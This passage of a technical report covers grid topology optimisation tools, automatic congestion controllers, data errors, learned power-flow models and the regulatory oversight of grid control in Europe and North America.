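Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues at TenneT and elsewhere have since improved the search. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes a method that finds every best trade-off between line loading, the number of open couplers, the number of changes and the time spent away from the usual grid arrangement. The method groups consecutive hours with the same arrangement into blocks, which greatly reduces the number of schedules to examine. For a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, it took less than three minutes once the flow calculations were complete. It found plans that an evolutionary search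 had missed, with few switching changes and no N-1 overloads in the DC model.

The word "exact" in the title describes the search, not the flow predictions. Groeneveld and colleagues state that a plan with no overloads in the DC model may still fail on AC feasibility, voltage, stability or protection.

### Validation and review at Elia Group

Elia Group, which owns the Belgian operator Elia and controls the German operator 50Hertz, has a program called ToOp that uses the DC search and AC validation described earlier. According to Elia Group, a user then reviews the proposed actions and can export them to other systems. Westerbeck and colleagues write that operational planners at two European transmission operators are evaluating ToOp.

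Operators in Germany typically have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions during day-ahead planning, and those in Belgium aim to finish in under 30. To leave time for human review, ToOp has a 15-minute limit, and importing the grid takes seven of those minutes. Its AC stage tests steady-state flows after outages but not short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, so operators have to order further studies if a plan seems to need them.

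A plan can pass this AC stage without making the grid secure. The program compares it with the grid's present arrangement, because redispatch will deal with any remaining overloads afterwards. On the larger test grid, the best plan reduced the total N-1 overload from 1,269 to 160 MW, and on the smaller one from 2,637 to 905 MW. This rule makes sense when planners have hours to arrange redispatch, but a runtime shield that used it would also have to ensure that the remaining overload was removed in time.

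The best plan on the smaller grid splits two substations and opens two lines. Another plan only opens two lines and leaves 918 MW of overload, 13 MW more than the best plan. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the second plan because 13 MW barely exceeds typical forecast errors and every extra switching action adds risk.

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The operators cited limits on voltage and voltage angles, the number of switching actions, and coordination with neighbouring grids. A linear check of thermal limits would therefore cover only part of what these operators consider before approving a plan.

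### How widely operators use such tools

NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, surveyed software suppliers and other operators in *Network Topology Optimisation*. It counted 13 transmission operators with tools in operation, but described the tools as partially developed and still limited to test environments or limited control-room support. In most cases, a support team runs the program and advises the operators. NESO describes a DC search followed by AC validation as a mature method for thermal limits, but it found no tool that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

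Only a handful of operators are in the early stages of using machine learning, according to a NESO survey. The survey also cites a North American tool that uses conventional optimisation and saved $100 million in congestion costs. These savings show that conventional optimisation can pay for itself, but they do not show how often the tool's predictions were wrong.

Developers in the United States are also keeping people involved in switching decisions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes software that reads the grid state and recommends switching steps to operators. POWER reports on a project led by Siemens Energy to generate safe switching options with AI and rank them by risk and operator preference. Operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it, although the project is titled "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale". The first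 phase is to produce a prototype and compare it with conventional power flow methods.

### Automatic control in France

RTE, the French transmission operator, allows a program to act without a person approving each order. In its ten-year development plan, RTE (2025) describes deploying automatic controllers that reduce renewable generation across a zone when the grid is overloaded. RTE compensates the producers, and the arrangement lets it postpone some new lines or build them with less capacity. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar purpose for projects in Japan and France.

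The NAZA controller works on the 63- and 90-kilovolt grids. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes three layers of control. A central layer sets targets days to minutes ahead, local controllers covering about ten substations each follow those targets within seconds, and substation protection responds within milliseconds. The local controllers use model predictive control, which means they calculate the best sequence of actions over a short period, carry out the first, and recalculate with new measurements.

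*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries in subtransmission* describes an early plan by RTE for three small zones, each with a 12 MW battery. It shows how work might be divided between layers of control. A local controller sends orders to batteries and power plants every five seconds. It has no forecast and cannot act preventively, so a higher-level scheduler carries out the N-1 analysis and decides, for example, when to discharge the battery in advance. People could not review each order at that speed, but they can set the controller's targets and limits.

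Curtailing power in steps, with frequent measurements, is more tolerant of model errors than a single switching action. Suppose a line carries 105 MW against a limit of 100 MW. The model predicts that each megawatt of curtailment lowers the flow by 0.5 MW, but the true effect is 0.4 MW. The controller curtails 10 MW, and the flow falls to 101 MW. After the next measurement, it curtails another 2 MW, and the flow falls to 100.2 MW. The line can carry the excess in the meantime under its emergency rating. A controller that opens a line cannot correct a mistake in small steps, and it may be too late to reverse the switch.

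### Errors in live data

Simulations usually give the check the correct switch positions, but a control room has to work them out from measurements and reports. MISO, which coordinated reliability across part of the Midwest, had the wrong status for a line on 14 August 2003, hours before the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Its state estimator failed to produce a usable result because its model showed a tripped line as in service. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on. The estimator then failed again because the model did not reflect the loss of another line. The joint US–Canadian investigation found that the estimator returned to full automatic operation about two minutes before the cascade began.

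A linear check that used the same model would have had the wrong PTDF matrix and returned an answer without any warning. The state estimator's failure at least showed that the model and the measurements disagreed. A check could therefore reject actions when the latest state estimate is missing, old or inconsistent with the measurements.

Keeping separate copies of the grid model can also cause errors. NESO found that most suppliers have difficulty connecting their tools to the control room's energy management system (EMS) and to SCADA, the system that collects measurements and switch positions. These suppliers therefore build their own copies of the grid model. If an operator records an open switch in one copy but not the other, the check can predict the wrong flows even if its calculations are correct. Importing a grid model can be complicated even without such mistakes. The grid file in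 ToOp's timing test combined more than 50 separate files.

Old measurements can also make an unsafe action look safe. Suppose a measurement is 30 seconds old and a solar park's output has since risen by 1 MW a second. If half the increase flows over one line, that line carries 15 MW more than the check assumes. Reviewers can detect the delay from an audit log only if it records each measurement's time as well as its value.

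Day-ahead tools depend on forecasts, which Viebahn and colleagues say are usually flawed. They propose testing GridOptions' plans afterwards against real-time snapshots of the grid. This could measure the rate of false acceptance in operation. The published results for GridOptions and ToOp do not include this rate, because the plans were evaluated using calculated flows.

### Protection settings and neighbouring operators

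In the disturbance of 4 November 2006, E.ON Netz switched off its line over the river, and the first line to trip afterwards connected its grid to that of its neighbour, RWE. Investigators found that the two companies used different protection settings at their ends of this line, and that E.ON Netz's dispatchers had not taken RWE's lower setting into account. A check that used only E.ON Netz's limits could have accepted a current high enough for RWE's equipment to disconnect the line.

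Neighbouring operators also affect the flows on a grid. Power from other countries' internal trades flows through the Dutch grid, and these loop flows depend partly on how neighbouring operators arrange their grids, which TenneT cannot control. TenneT requested an exemption from a European rule on minimum capacity for cross-border trade, arguing that loop flows would contribute to a security risk if the rule applied in full.

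Two operators can each check their own action correctly and still overload a line together. Suppose a line near a border has 10 MW of spare capacity, and each operator plans a redispatch that would add 8 MW to it. Each plan passes its check because neither check includes the other plan, but if both operators act, the line ends up 6 MW over its limit. IT Brief UK reports that TenneT's ReFlow system runs security calculations on domestic and foreign grid models with operational forecasts. These calculations include whatever the neighbours have already put in their models, but operators who act at nearly the same time still need to tell each other first.

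### Learned models as fast power flow solvers

Some developers want to replace the physical calculation with a neural network. Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch searches for places where large new loads, such as data centres, could connect to the grid. It uses a grid foundation model, a large neural network trained on voltages, power and frequency under many conditions. R&D World quotes Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security, as claiming speed-ups of up to 1,000 times. He said connection studies that used to take months now take minutes.

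The claim is about planning studies, not checks on live actions. At 1,000 times the speed, a three-month calculation would take about two hours. Neither R&D World nor POWER names the conventional solver used in the comparison or gives the network's errors. The choice of solver matters because Donnot and colleagues found that well-optimised conventional solvers were faster than the three neural networks they tested.

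An auditor who has the trained weights, software and input data can repeat the neural network's calculation. If the output includes the voltages and angles at every bus, the auditor can also check it independently by putting these values into the AC power-flow equations and calculating the power imbalance. A large imbalance means the prediction is wrong. Even when the imbalance is small, the predicted state may still be unstable.

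Unlike a linear model, a neural network has no explicit assumptions for an auditor to test. NESO warns in its survey that learned methods are fragile when the grid changes and less accurate on unfamiliar data, both of which matter for switching. If the model's owner keeps the weights private, an outside auditor cannot repeat the result and can only compare it with a separate calculation.

The speed is still useful for screening, although an AC solver that has to test every accepted action adds its own time.

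### Readable rules are not safety checks

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, replaced a neural-network controller with a decision tree that people can read. They trained the neural network on a 14-bus grid with 219 available actions. They then recorded its choices in states where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, and trained the tree to imitate those choices. The tree has 100 leaves (end points) and reaches a decision after at most 18 yes-or-no tests.

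The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week test runs, compared with 37 for the neural network and 3 for a controller that did nothing. One likely reason is that the network sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. The network had also only partly converged during training.

An operator can read the decision tree to see why it chose an action. Its first test checks which busbar a particular element is connected to, and one leaf, which proposes rearranging substation 8, covers 89.6 per cent of the recorded examples. But unlike a linear check, the tree does not calculate the flows that will follow an action. In one run, it completed all three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit.

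The tree also does not fully explain the neural network it replaced. The two agreed on the first choice in 78.3 per cent of test states, but the network relied mainly on line loading and the tree mainly on busbar positions. An engineer who reads the tree can see how it decides but may learn little about the original network. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that a real installation would need contingency checks, a conservative fallback, and limits enforced independently of the learned model.

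The tree's small size could make it easier to run a worst-case search like that of Venzke and colleagues. With 100 leaves, it can output at most 100 different actions, and each leaf applies to a set of states defined by simple thresholds.

### Legal and reliability requirements

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that prevents overloads may therefore be high-risk, while one that only reduces costs may not be. A linear check with fixed formulas and no learned parts is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

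For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output or stop the system. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness under the Act, and they could include a runtime shield and its fallback. These duties will apply to electricity systems from 2 December 2027, after an amending law postponed them.

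The Act does not require an independent check of each grid action. It leaves the form of oversight for the electricity supply to the provider and the operator, so a person who can stop the controller may be enough, even if nobody reviews each action. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, the Act generally requires at least two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

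In North America, the reliability organisation NERC sets mandatory standards for the bulk power system. Its standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that the grid's current condition and its condition after possible outages are assessed at least every 30 minutes. The requirement applies whether a person or a program operates the switches, but it does not require a check of each action. A controller that acts every five minutes could take five actions between two assessments.
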